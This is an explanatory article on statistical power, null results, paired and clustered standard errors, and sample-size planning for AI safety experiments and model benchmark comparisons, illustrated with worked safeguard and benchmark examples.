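# Statistical Power and What a Non-Significant Result Can Show in AI Safety Experiments

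## What it means when an experiment finds no significant difference

Statistical power is the probability that an experiment gives a statistically significant result when a true effect of a given size exists. Researchers mostly use it before an experiment to work out how many patients, questions or test runs they need. It also matters afterwards, when they have to interpret a non-significant result.

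Many experiments in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, find no significant difference. For example, one team adds a safeguard to a model and sees no significant drop in harmful answers. Another gives novices access to a model and finds that they do not significantly outperform novices without it at a dangerous task. Each team has a null result, meaning that the test finds no statistically significant difference. A null result does not by itself mean that there is no difference. There may be no effect, or only one too small to matter, but the experiment may also have been too small to detect an effect that does matter. Readers can't tell which is the case from a report that says only "no significant difference". Telling them apart takes some arithmetic, which one invented example can show in full.

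### A safeguard that halves unsafe answers

Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 20% of the prompts in a large pool of harmful requests. Its developer adds a safeguard, such as a filter that checks each answer before it is sent. The safeguard cuts the rate to 10%, but nobody knows this yet. To test the safeguard, researchers draw 100 prompts at random and give them to the model without it. Then they draw a separate 100 and give them to the model with it. Each set is one arm of the experiment.

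Chance can hide a real effect. If a model's true rate of unsafe answers is 20%, a sample of 100 answers will contain between 12 and 28 unsafe ones about 95% of the time. If a safeguard halves the true rate to 10%, that range becomes 4 to 16. Because the two ranges overlap, the safeguard can easily appear to do very little.

A significance test is the standard way to deal with this. The researchers start from the null hypothesis, here that the safeguard makes no difference, and calculate a p-value. This is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one they observed, if the null hypothesis and every other assumption in the calculation held. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress those other assumptions, such as that sampling was random and that nobody used the p-values to choose which analysis to publish.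 They also warn against reading the p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. A p-value of 0.12 does not mean there is a 12% chance that the safeguard makes no difference, because the calculation already assumes that it makes none.

Before collecting data, the researchers choose a significance level, alpha, usually 5%. They call the difference significant if the p-value is at or below alpha. They can make two kinds of error. A false positive, or type I error, is a significant result when the safeguard does nothing, and its probability is alpha. A false negative, or type II error, is a null result when the safeguard works, and its probability is one minus the power.

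Suppose a safeguard halves the rate of unsafe answers, from 20% to 10%, and researchers test it with 100 prompts per arm. The standard error of the difference between the arms, which is the typical size of the chance error in it, is √(0.20 × 0.80/100 + 0.10 × 0.90/100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. A difference is significant at the 5% level when it exceeds about 1.96 standard errors, in this case 9.8 points. The true difference of 10 points is almost exactly at that threshold, so chance is about as likely to push the estimate below it as above it. The power is therefore about 50%, which means the experiment would fail to detect the safeguard's effect about half the time.

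Using more prompts raises power by shrinking the standard error. At 200 per arm, the standard error is 3.5 points and the threshold falls to 6.9. The researchers then miss the effect only if chance puts the observed difference more than 3 points below the true one, and power rises to about 80%. At 330 per arm, the standard error is about 2.75 points, the threshold is 5.4, and power reaches about 95%. In general, power is close to Φ(*d*/SE − 1.96), where *d* is the true difference, SE is its standard error, and Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*.

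Researchers can estimate power by simulating the experiment instead of using the formula. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) recommend this in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* for language-technology research, where they found that underpowered experiments were common. For the safeguard, a computer would generate thousands of datasets with true rates of 20% and 10%, run the planned test on each, and count how often the result was significant in the right direction. Simulation also works for complex designs that have no simple formula.

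The calculation can also start from the design and give the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest true effect the design would detect with a stated power, usually 80%. It comes to about 2.8 standard errors. With 100 prompts per arm and a starting rate of 20%, that is a cut of about 13 points, to roughly 7%. Researchers can then compare this figure with the smallest effect that would change a decision. If the developer would ship a safeguard that removed 5 points, 100 or even 200 prompts per arm is far too few, and the experiment would need about 900. Precision grows only with the square root of the sample size, so detecting an effect half as large takes roughly four times as many prompts.

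All these numbers assume that each prompt is an independent draw. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) gives the standard cautionary example, in which a student simulates a million data packets in a single run, treats them as a million independent observations, and gets a misleadingly small standard error. Testing ten rewordings of each of ten harmful requests raises the same problem, because the resulting 100 prompts can provide much less information than 100 independent ones.

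### How far a null result should move belief

Now let the experiment come back not significant. Take just two hypotheses: either the safeguard cuts the rate from 20% to 10%, or it does nothing. If it works, the probability of a null result is one minus the power. If it does nothing, the probability of a null result is one minus alpha, or 95%. Dividing one by the other gives the evidence ratio:

(1 − power) / (1 − alpha)

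By Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior odds that the safeguard works by this ratio gives the odds after the result. Someone who began at even odds ends up as follows.

| Prompts per arm | Power for a cut from 20% to 10% | Evidence ratio of a null result | Probability that the safeguard works, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 50% | about 0.5 | about 34% |
| 200 | about 80% | about 0.2 | about 17% |
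| 330 | about 95% | about 0.05 | about 5% |

All three papers would report "no significant difference". With 100 prompts per arm, that result should make an undecided reader mildly sceptical that there is a difference, and with 330 it should come close to settling the question.

Confidence after a non-significant result also depends on confidence beforehand. Someone with good reason to be 80% confident in the safeguard at the start would still be about 68% confident after the smallest experiment and 46% after the middle one. Greenland and colleagues list a common mistake that ignores this, which is to accept the null hypothesis after a test with 90% power and think the risk of being wrong is 10%. The 10% is how often such a test misses a real effect of the stated size. The chance that accepting the null hypothesis is wrong in a particular case depends on how plausible the effect was to begin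 with.

A significant result is usually stronger evidence than a null result. It multiplies the odds of a real effect by power divided by alpha, which is about 10 at 100 prompts per arm, while a null result only halves the odds. The two are equally strong when power reaches 95%, where each changes the odds by a factor of 19. At the conventional target of 80% power, the miss rate is four times the false alarm rate. That may be a fair trade for a scientist looking for discoveries, but it is a strange one for somebody checking that a model is *not* dangerous, because a miss is then the more serious error.

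The evidence ratio is also specific to one effect size. The 330-prompt experiment has about 95% power to detect a 10-point cut but only about 10% power to detect a 2-point cut. For the 2-point cut, its null result has an evidence ratio of about 0.95, so it provides almost no evidence about whether a cut of that size exists. A claim of 95% power is therefore incomplete unless it states the effect size.

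### The estimate and its interval

The calculation so far has used only whether the result was significant, which ignores most of the data. Suppose the experiment with 100 prompts per arm finds 20 unsafe answers without the safeguard and 12 with it. The estimated effect is a reduction of 8 percentage points, but the p-value is about 0.12, so the result is not significant.

A 95% confidence interval is the range of effect sizes that the data do not reject at the 5% level. Here it runs from about 2 points worse to about 18 points better, so it includes zero, 10, and improvements the developer would be very pleased with. If the assumptions hold, 95% of intervals built this way over many repetitions would contain the true value, which is not strictly the same as a 95% probability that this one does.

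Taking the estimate into account reverses the previous section's conclusion. An observed cut of 8 points is much closer to 10 than to 0, and under a normal approximation it is about three times as probable if the safeguard works as if it does nothing. The verdict alone gave odds of about two to one against the safeguard, while the full result gives about three to one in favour. Both calculations are correct, but the first uses less information. "Not significant" covers every outcome from a safeguard that seems to make things worse to one that seems to help by 9 points, and taken together those outcomes are more typical of a useless safeguard, even though a cut of 8 points is more typical of one that works. The fuller calculation is better whenever the numbers it needs are available.

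By contrast, an experiment with 330 prompts per arm might find 66 unsafe answers without the safeguard and 63 with it. The confidence interval for the safeguard's effect then runs from about 5 percentage points worse to 7 better, which excludes a 10-point cut. These results are more than 50 times more likely if the safeguard has no effect than if it cuts unsafe answers by 10 points. Knowing only that the difference was non-significant would give a ratio of 20 to 1.

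High power does not guarantee that a non-significant result supports the null hypothesis over the alternative. In *Nonsignificance Plus High Power Does Not Imply Support for the Null Over the Alternative*, Greenland (2012) gives a hypothetical drug trial with 48 adverse events among 1,000 treated patients and 32 among 1,000 on placebo. The p-value is 0.07, and the power to detect a doubling of risk is over 85%. The estimated effect is a 50% increase in risk, with a confidence interval from a 3% decrease to a 133% increase, and the data are about 2.3 times as probable under a doubling as under no effect. A reader who saw only the p-value and the power would miss this and conclude that the drug probably doesn't double the risk.

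People can still misinterpret results reported with confidence intervals. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies in which over 15,000 students, researchers, clinicians and statistics teachers interpreted statistical results. Misreadings were widespread in every group. Showing people estimates with intervals instead of p-values reduced some of the errors, but many remained. An interval does at least show the size of effect an experiment may have missed, so a reader might notice it.

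### Is absence of evidence evidence of absence?

In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Altman and Bland (1995) criticized doctors for calling a trial "negative" when it found no significant difference. The label implied that the trial had shown the treatments to be equally good, which it usually had not. They cited a survey of 71 trials with p-values above 0.1, of which only 30% were large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference between treatments.

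Altman and Bland's worst example was a trial that compared the drug octreotide with sclerotherapy, an injection treatment, in patients with bleeding veins. The investigators reported a calculation showing that they needed 1,800 patients, but they had only 100, and Altman and Bland put the trial's power at 5%. The investigators concluded that the two treatments were equally effective, even though their confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

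With power and alpha both at 5%, the evidence ratio is 0.95/0.95, or 1, so a non-significant result should not change anyone's belief about whether the effect exists.

The likelihood ratio equals 1, making a null result uninformative, only when power equals alpha, that is, when the test is no more likely to give a significant result with the effect than without it. When power exceeds alpha, a null result is more probable without the effect than with it, so it is evidence of absence. If a significant result would have raised your confidence in the effect, a null result has to lower it, though perhaps only slightly. A null result from 100 prompts per arm is weak evidence that the safeguard doesn't achieve its 10-point cut, while one from 330 per arm is strong evidence.

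"Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is better read as a warning about sample size than as a rule of logic. Altman and Bland, who used it as their title, were more careful in the text. They wrote that a non-significant trial *usually* shows only an absence of evidence, and they asked for evidence against a suspected link when the stakes called for it. Martin Burton discusses large samples on the blog of Cochrane UK, which promotes systematic reviews of medical research. When reviewers have large numbers of patients and still find no detectable difference, they can conclude that for practical purposes the treatment does not work, because any remaining effect is trivially small. Researchers make that claim formally with an equivalence test, which can show that an effect is smaller than a margin declared in advance.

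Non-significant results can also combine into strong evidence of an effect, which counting how many studies reached significance can miss. Altman and Bland describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs, mostly streptokinase, given after heart attacks. Only five trials were significant, yet the combined data showed a 22% reduction in deaths. The individual non-significant results had long delayed recognition of the treatment. Greenland and colleagues give a smaller example in which five studies, each with a non-significant p-value of 0.10, have a combined p-value of 0.01.

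Altman and Bland question whether anyone should be comfortable with the claim that there is "no evidence" that an exposure causes harm when the evidence is merely unclear. They advise checking first whether any data exist, then looking at the size of the association rather than a p-value. This is hardest for small risks, because the confidence intervals are likely to be wide, and a harm so rare that it never appears in a test needs a separate calculation.

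### Power computed after the result is in

When a study finds a null result, a reviewer may well ask whether it had enough power. It is tempting to answer with "observed power", which is the power the study would have if the true effect were equal to the observed effect. Some widely used statistics packages have printed this number automatically.

Observed power is useless for interpreting the result. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, showed that it is a fixed function of the p-value, because both depend on how many standard errors separate the estimate from zero. A result exactly at the 5% threshold has an observed power of about 50%, whatever the experiment's subject or size. A p-value of 0.12, as in the 20-against-12 result above, corresponds to about 34%. Reporting observed power alongside the p-value therefore adds no information.

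Worse, people usually interpret observed power backwards. They reason that if power was high and the test still found no significant difference, there is probably no effect. Of the two invented experiments, the small, inconclusive one has an observed power of 34%. The large one, with 66 unsafe answers against 63, has a p-value of about 0.77 and an observed power of about 6%. By that reasoning, the small experiment is better evidence that the safeguard is useless, even though it estimated an 8-point improvement and the large experiment nearly ruled out a 10-point one. Hoenig and Heisey call this the "power approach paradox".

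Schmidt (2025), in *Addressing common inferential mistakes when failing to reject the null-hypothesis*, describes two medical results that have the same p-value (0.71) and observed power (7%) but very different precision. Both are ratios comparing the rate of an event in two groups, where 1 means no difference. One ratio is 0.86 with an interval from 0.39 to 1.91, and the other is 1.00 with an interval from 0.99 to 1.01. The first study could have missed a near doubling of risk, while the second estimates the effect to within about 1%.

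If the developer decided before seeing any data that a 10-point cut was worth having, the design's power to detect that cut provides information that the p-value does not contain, and it is required to calculate the evidence ratio. Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) objects that statisticians treat power computed after an experiment as suspect and power computed beforehand as beyond reproach, and that this contrast is often unwarranted. That seems right as far as it goes, since the same calculation is no worse for being done later. Its value depends on whether the effect size came from the decision at stake or from the noisy estimate under examination.

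Hoenig and Heisey reject using power to interpret a null result, even power at an effect that scientists consider important. They see only a very limited place for power in data analysis, such as checking whether several experiments were alike except in sample size. In their counterexample, the estimate is 2 and the standard error is just over 1. The confidence interval runs from −0.01 to 4.01, so the result just misses significance. Power against a true effect of 4 is about 97%, so a non-significant result is more than 35 times as likely if the true effect is 0 as it is if the true effect is 4. But the interval includes 4, and the estimate is exactly halfway between 0 and 4, so the data as a whole favour neither value.

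The objection is correct, but it limits the evidence ratio rather than refuting it. Error Statistics' *Nonsignificance Plus High Power Does Not Imply Support for the Null Over the Alternative* (2016), a blog post that takes its title from Greenland's paper, blames people who misuse power analysis rather than power analysis itself. When the interval is available, it supersedes the power calculation. But many papers report little more than the sample size and whether the result was significant, and then the best a reader can do is calculate power against the smallest effect that matters.

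The effect size used in a power calculation has to be chosen honestly, though. Greenland served as an expert for the plaintiffs in a lawsuit over whether gabapentin, an epilepsy drug, raised the risk of suicidal behaviour. The defence's statistician testified that the pooled trials, with 4,932 subjects, had 80% power. That was the power to detect a 3.18-fold increase in risk, which nobody had alleged and which Greenland says the statistician chose by working backwards from 80%. The calculation also assumed a placebo rate of 0.22%, taken from trials of all epilepsy drugs, although only one of the 2,029 placebo patients in the gabapentin trials was a case, a rate of 0.05%. Greenland recalculated the power for a doubling of risk, a common rule of thumb in such lawsuits. It was under 25% with the defence's placebo rate and under 10% with the rate from the gabapentin trials. With power under 10%,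 a null result has an evidence ratio of about 0.95 or higher, so the trials, which recorded three cases in all, provided almost no evidence for either side.

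## Two models compared on the same benchmark questions

The safeguard experiment used a separate set of prompts for each arm, but researchers usually compare AI models on the same questions. They give both models a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers, and compare the average scores. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) set out a way to plan and analyse such comparisons that has become standard ("evals" is short for evaluations). Its methods come mostly from the statistics of experiments in other sciences. Miller works at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

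### Two sources of chance in a score

Miller treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger population of questions. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language summary of Miller's paper, calls this population the "question universe". Researchers want to know a model's average score over the whole population, and they use its average score on the benchmark as an estimate.

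The measured difference between two models depends partly on which questions were sampled. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of 100 true-or-false questions on which model A gets 50 right and model B gets 52. If each model always gives the same answer to a given question, rerunning the test would produce 50 and 52 every time, which looks very reliable. But A's score on a random sample of 100 questions has a standard deviation of about 5, so a different and equally good set of questions could easily put A ahead.

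The other source of chance is the model itself. Language models usually generate text by sampling from a set of probabilities, so the same model can answer a question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Miller writes the score on question *i* as

*s*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ + *ε*ᵢ

where *x*ᵢ is the average score the model would get if it answered question *i* over and over, and *ε*ᵢ is the chance deviation on this attempt. With *n* independent questions, the variance of the average score is

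(Var(*x*) + E[*σ*ᵢ²]) / *n*

Var(*x*) measures how much the questions differ in difficulty for this model. E[*σ*ᵢ²] is the variance of repeated answers to the same question, averaged over questions. The standard error is the square root of the whole expression.

In Miller's running example, each answer is right or wrong, and the model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. Var(*x*) is then 1/12 and E[*σ*ᵢ²] is 1/6, so two thirds of the variance comes from randomness in the answers. With 1,000 questions and one answer to each, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points.

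The assumption of random sampling is convenient but false, since benchmark writers choose their questions. The standard error accounts for chance variation in which questions are drawn, but not for any systematic difference between those questions and what users will ask. Wang also mentions cases where performance on other questions is irrelevant and only the randomness in the model's answers matters, such as driving tests with published questions and famous open problems in mathematics. Safety tests are rarely like this, because their developers want to know how a model responds to harmful requests in general.

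### Why both models should get the same questions

If A scores 50% on this year's exam and B scores 60% on last year's, B may just have had an easier exam. If they sat the same exam, as Wang points out, the same 10-point gap is stronger evidence. A paired comparison uses this by comparing the models question by question. Researchers subtract B's score from A's on each question and treat the *n* differences as their data:

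SE = √(Var(*s*_A − *s*_B) / *n*)

A question that is hard for both models lowers both scores and largely drops out of the difference. Miller gives an equivalent formula for readers who have only summary figures:

SE = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2*r* × SE_A × SE_B)

Here *r* is the correlation between the two models' question scores. When *r* is zero, the formula is the same as the one for two separate sets of questions. When the two models have equal standard errors, pairing multiplies the variance by 1 − *r*. Anthropic reports correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 for frontier models on popular benchmarks. At 0.3, pairing reduces the variance as much as using 1.4 times as many questions, and at 0.7 as much as using 3.3 times as many. Pairing requires no extra testing, only the correlation or both models' scores on each question. Miller asks authors to publish paired differences, their standard errors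 and the correlations.

When answers are scored as right or wrong, only the questions on which the models disagree help show which is better. McNemar's test, which Card and colleagues describe as the standard test for comparing classifiers on paired data, uses only those questions. Suppose two models each score about 80% on 1,000 questions. With separate question sets, the minimum detectable effect would be about 5 points. With the same questions, it would be about 4 points if the models disagree on 20% of them and about 2 points if they disagree on 5%.

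This matters a lot for safeguards, because a model with a safeguard behaves much like the same model without one. In the earlier example of a filter that halves unsafe answers from 20% to 10%, a test with 100 separate prompts per arm had about 50% power. Suppose the researchers instead collect 100 answers from the unprotected model and run the filter over those same answers. The filter can only remove unsafe answers, so every difference between the two arms favors the filter, and the power rises to over 90%.

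Miller illustrates paired comparisons with two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought, on three real benchmarks. MATH tests mathematical reasoning, HumanEval tests Python programming, and MGSM tests grade-school mathematics in several languages.

| Benchmark | Questions | Galleon minus Dreadnought | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | +2.5 points | +1.2 to +3.8 |
| HumanEval | 164 | −3.1 points | −7.2 to +1.0 |
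| MGSM | 2,500 | −2.7 points | −6.1 to +0.7 |

Dreadnought scores higher on two of the three benchmarks, but Miller argues that a careful analyst would lean towards Galleon, because only its lead on MATH is significant. That is right about MATH, but the other two results don't show that the models are equal. Both intervals include a Dreadnought lead of 6 points and exclude a Galleon lead of more than 1 point. For someone choosing a model to write Python, the HumanEval comparison is unresolved, with a mild lean towards Dreadnought.

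### How many questions a comparison needs

Miller's sample-size formula for a paired comparison is

*n* = (*z*_{α/2} + *z*_β)² × (*ω*² + *σ*_A²/*K*_A + *σ*_B²/*K*_B) / *δ*²

The first bracket depends on the error rates. For a 5% significance level, *z*_{α/2} is 1.96, and for 80% power, *z*_β is 0.84. Their sum is 2.8, which is the number of standard errors in the minimum detectable effect in the safeguard example.

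The second bracket is the variance of the difference on a single question. *ω*² is the variance across questions of the true difference between the models, after pairing removes the difficulty the models share. *σ*_A² and *σ*_B² are the average variances of each model's answers to a given question, and *K*_A and *K*_B are the numbers of answers the researchers collect from each model per question. *δ* is the difference they want to be able to detect.

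For his main example Miller sets *ω*² to 1/9, a value that describes a pair of models with evenly spread scores and a correlation of one third. (He gives the correlation as 0.5, but that is an arithmetic slip, since 0.5 would make *ω*² 1/12.) He assumes no randomness in the answers. To detect a 3-point difference with 80% power, researchers then need

*n* = 2.8² × (1/9) / 0.03² ≈ 969

independent questions (using the unrounded value of 2.8016 for the first bracket). With a correlation of 0.5 the requirement would be about 727. Miller concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000.

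The required number of questions depends heavily on the assumption about randomness. If each model gives one sampled answer per question, and those answers are as variable as in his running example, *σ*_A² and *σ*_B² are each 1/6. The bracket then grows from 1/9 to 4/9, and the requirement rises from 969 questions to nearly 3,900. So a comparison that gives a null result on a 1,000-question benchmark, with one answer per question, may easily have missed a 3-point difference.

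Researchers can estimate the variances from earlier results on the same benchmark. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that calculates the number of questions needed for a target power, or the power for a given number of questions. The library can also run simulations for cases where two models' results on a question are correlated because both depend on the question's difficulty.

In 2020, before Miller, Card and colleagues estimated the minimum detectable effect for an attempt to beat the best model on each task in GLUE, a popular collection of language-understanding tasks. They compared it with the average improvement in papers that claimed a new record, and some test sets were too small to reliably detect an improvement of that size. On MRPC, with 1,725 test items, the minimum detectable effect was 1.6 points and the average claimed improvement was 0.6. On SST-2, with 1,821 items,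 the figures were 1.0 and 0.6, and on WNLI, with 147, they were 5.3 and 1.7. On QQP, with 391,000 items, the minimum detectable effect was about 0.1 points, below the average improvement of 0.4.

Most of the papers did not report a significance test on the test set. Card and colleagues estimated the improvement to expect and how often the models would agree, and from these predicted that only 46% of the comparisons had adequate power. They suggested that it might be time to stop using MRPC and SST-2 to compare models.

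Low power also inflates the effects seen in significant results. In the first safeguard experiment, with 100 prompts per arm, the true cut was 10 points, but only a cut of at least 9.8 points counted as significant. The significant results would therefore show an average cut of about 14 points. If researchers published only those results, readers would think the safeguard 40% more effective than it was.

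Adding questions reduces only the chance error that comes from sampling questions. *Signal and Noise* (2025) measured how much scores change between successive checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. A benchmark of about 30,000 machine-generated questions was noisier by this measure than 300 questions from ARC-Easy, an established question set. Adding questions also cannot remove the error that comes from differences between separately trained models.

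### Asking each question more than once

A benchmark may have a fixed number of questions, and good new ones are hard to write, but researchers can easily collect more answers to the existing ones. If a model answers each question *K* times and researchers use its average score on the question, the answer variance falls from *σ*² to *σ*²/*K*.

Miller calculates the minimum detectable effect for 198 questions, with *ω*² at 1/9 and both answer variances at 1/6. Sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers it from 13.2 percentage points to 7.5. The other rows here use the same formula.

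| Answers per question from each model | Minimum detectable effect with 198 questions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13.2 points |
| 2 | 10.5 points |
| 4 | 8.8 points |
| 10 | 7.5 points |
| 100 | 6.7 points |
| No limit | 6.6 points |

The first nine extra answers per question reduce the minimum detectable effect by nearly 6 points, and the next ninety reduce it by less than one. Repeated answers give a more precise estimate of each model's true average on these 198 questions, but no information about other questions. For a single model's score, Miller shows that *K* answers per question leave (1 + 2/*K*)/3 of the original variance in his running example. Two answers remove a third of it and four remove half, but no number removes more than two thirds. His rule is to stop adding answers once the answer variance divided by *K* is small compared with the variance between questions.

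When researchers can get new questions, adding them increases statistical power more than collecting repeated answers to the same questions. With ten answers to each of 198 questions, each model gives 1,980 answers, and the minimum detectable effect is 7.5 points. If each model instead answered 1,980 different questions once each, the minimum detectable effect would be 4.2 points.

Researchers can remove the answer variance altogether when a model answers multiple-choice questions without writing out its reasoning first. They can score each question by the probability the model assigns to the correct option, which is equivalent to averaging the scores of unlimited resampled answers.

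Miller advises against lowering a model's temperature to make its answers vary less, unless the low temperature is itself the object of study. Temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is, and at zero the model always picks the most probable word, so its answers stop varying. Suppose that a model's chances of being right on the questions in a true-or-false test are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, it always gets a question right if its chance was above one half and always gets it wrong if its chance was below. The variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and resampling cannot reduce it. In another of his examples, lowering the temperature also raises the average score from 67% to 75%, so the test no longer measures the model as people would use it.

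Miller's paper left open how much resampling helps on real benchmarks. Wang, a researcher at Meta, measured the noise from randomness in the answers and the noise from the choice of questions for more than 100,000 pairs of models. After pairing, the noise from randomness in the answers was usually larger. Averaging several answers to each question reduces that noise, so it is especially useful in paired comparisons.

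Wang gives figures for two models near 50% accuracy on HumanEval's 164 problems. An unpaired comparison with one answer per problem needs an observed difference of 11 points to reach significance. Either pairing the results or averaging over several answers per problem lowers this threshold to about 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. The minimum detectable effects are about 1.4 times as large as these thresholds. A null result from an unpaired, single-answer comparison on HumanEval is therefore weak evidence against a difference of 5 or even 10 points, but using both methods on the same problems might show whether such a difference exists.

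### Questions that come in groups

Every formula so far assumes that the questions are independent draws. Many benchmarks break this assumption. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage of text, and MGSM contains the same problems translated into different languages. A model that misunderstands a passage will probably get several of the questions about it wrong, so the tenth question on a passage adds less information than the first question on a new one.

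A clustered standard error allows for this. To calculate it, researchers take each question's deviation from the average score and add up the deviations within each group. They square each group's total, sum the squares over all groups, take the square root and divide by *n*. If a model tends to get whole groups right or wrong together, the deviations within a group pile up and the standard error grows. If answers within a group are unrelated, the deviations tend to cancel and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. Miller writes the formula so that the correction is visible:

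SE_clustered = √(SE² + (1/*n*²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (*s*_{i,c} − *s̄*)(*s*_{j,c} − *s̄*))

SE is the ordinary standard error, *c* runs over groups, *i* and *j* run over different questions in the same group, and *s̄* is the average score. To compare two models, researchers apply the same calculation to the differences between their scores on each question.

In Miller's measurements with Anthropic models, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the naive one on DROP, 1.88 times on MGSM and 1.10 times on RACE-H. Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, squaring each ratio gives the factor by which clustering reduces the effective sample size.

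| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ratio of errors | Ratio squared | Effective number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 9.3 | about 1,000 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 3.5 | about 700 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 1.2 | about 2,900 |

DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H and yields about a third as much information about a model's average score.

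Survey statisticians call the squared ratio the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives an approximation that goes back to the statistician Leslie Kish in 1965:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the number of observations per group, and the intraclass correlation, *ρ*, is the share of the total variance that lies between groups. Researchers can use the approximation for planning by trying plausible values of *ρ* before they have any data. The formula gives a *ρ* of about 0.28 for MGSM, which has ten versions of each problem and a design effect of 3.5.

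Clustering explains the width of one interval in the Galleon and Dreadnought example. Dreadnought led by 2.7 points on MGSM. A paired analysis that treated the 2,500 questions as independent would give a standard error of about 1 point, which would make the lead clearly significant. The correct standard error, which accounts for clustering, is 1.7 points, so the lead is not significant.

### Groups in safety tests

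Safety researchers often create groups of related results without meaning to. They may test one harmful request in many wordings, insert different topics into the same jailbreak template (a jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training), or collect many answers to one prompt. A thousand answers to a single prompt give a very precise estimate of how often the model fails on that prompt, but almost no information about any other.

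Grouped prompts can severely reduce power. The largest safeguard experiment, with 330 prompts per arm, had about 95% power to detect a cut from 20% to 10%. Suppose that each set of 330 prompts consists of 33 requests in ten wordings each, with an intraclass correlation of 0.3. The design effect is then 3.7, so each set provides about as much information as 89 independent prompts. Power falls to about 47%, and the evidence ratio of a null result rises from 0.05 to about 0.56, so a result that would have been strong evidence against a cut of that size is now weak evidence. If a team also ignored the grouping in its analysis, its nominal 5% test would give a false positive about 31% of the time when the safeguard did nothing.

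*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) states the same condition for tests that look for rare harmful outputs. Its calculations use the number of "approximately independent" trials, so a suite of 520 prompts provides as much evidence as 520 such trials only if the prompts are not variations on a few themes.

In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when models name individual people, four models answered each of 120 prompts five times. The intraclass correlation was 0.258 and the design effect 5.9, so the 2,400 answers provided as much statistical information as about 407 independent answers.

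Even a small correlation between observations on the same item matters when each item has many observations. *AMEL* (2026), which studied how earlier messages bias a model's judgments, had 8,387 observations on 63 items. The intraclass correlation was 0.066, but with 133 observations per item, the effective sample size was about 870. If all the observations were independent, the study would have over 99% power to detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations at a significance level corrected for 22 tests. With an effective sample size of 870, the power to detect the same effect is a little under 50%.

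Giving every prompt to every model removes some of the problem. Prompts that are hard for all the models lower all their scores, so the shared difficulty cancels when the scores are subtracted. *Who Gets Named* therefore applied its design effect to comparisons between sets of prompts and not to comparisons between models, where it would have corrected in the wrong direction. For the same reason, Miller's ratios, which he measured on single models' scores, may not apply to the difference between two models.

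Pairing does not always remove the effect of variation between tasks. One model may be better than another at some tasks and worse at others, so the paired differences also vary from task to task, and repeating the same tasks won't average this out. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of how models edit long computer programs, ran 36 tasks 13 times each and measured paired differences between two conditions. The design effect still ranged from 2.4 to 12.4, depending on the model and the outcome. With a design effect of 12.4, the 468 pairs give about as much information as 38 independent pairs, hardly more than the 36 tasks.

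That study's original power calculation required 55 pairs per model for one outcome and 92 runs per arm for another, and the experiment had far more. But the calculation assumed independent observations, and the authors acknowledge that it no longer applied once the task became the unit of analysis. They note that more tasks, but not more repetitions, would have raised the power. They reported the smallest effects they could have detected with 36 tasks instead of calculating power from the observed effects. For correctness, the smallest detectable effect ranged from 3 to 21 points depending on the model.

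Anthropic advises clustering on the unit of randomization, meaning whatever the researchers drew or assigned independently. If they chose requests and then reworded them, each request and its rewordings form one group. When they randomly assign whole conversations to a safeguard, each conversation is a group, however many messages it contains.

### When there are only a few groups

Clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are few groups. The formula uses one total per group, so with 12 groups it estimates the variance from 12 numbers, however many answers each group contains. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a standard minimum of about 50 groups and puts the false positive rate of a nominal 5% test at 8% to 12% when there are between 11 and 20. The same error makes confidence intervals too narrow, so a null result appears to rule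 out more effects than it does.

Having too few groups is a problem whenever researchers want to generalise about models rather than prompts, because each model is then a group and few studies include 50 models. Corrections for small numbers of groups widen the confidence intervals, which makes it more important to work out how small an effect the study could have detected.

*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) did this for a series of null results. AI agents traded in prediction markets, where the price of a share reflects the traders' estimate of how likely an event is. Each of three agents held part of the information needed to answer a yes-or-no question. If they could infer one another's information from the trades, the price would move to the correct answer. The first wave had 1,772 markets and 12 teams of agents, built from eight models including Claude Haiku 4.5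 and GPT-5 mini.

Economic theory predicted that the market's accuracy would not depend on whether the agents could post comments, whether the prompt told them to plan ahead, the starting price or the number of trading rounds. None of the four had a significant effect on average. But because the theory predicted null results, an experiment with low statistical power would have seemed to confirm it. Galanis raises this problem himself, noting that conservative standard errors could make it artificially easy to get a null result.

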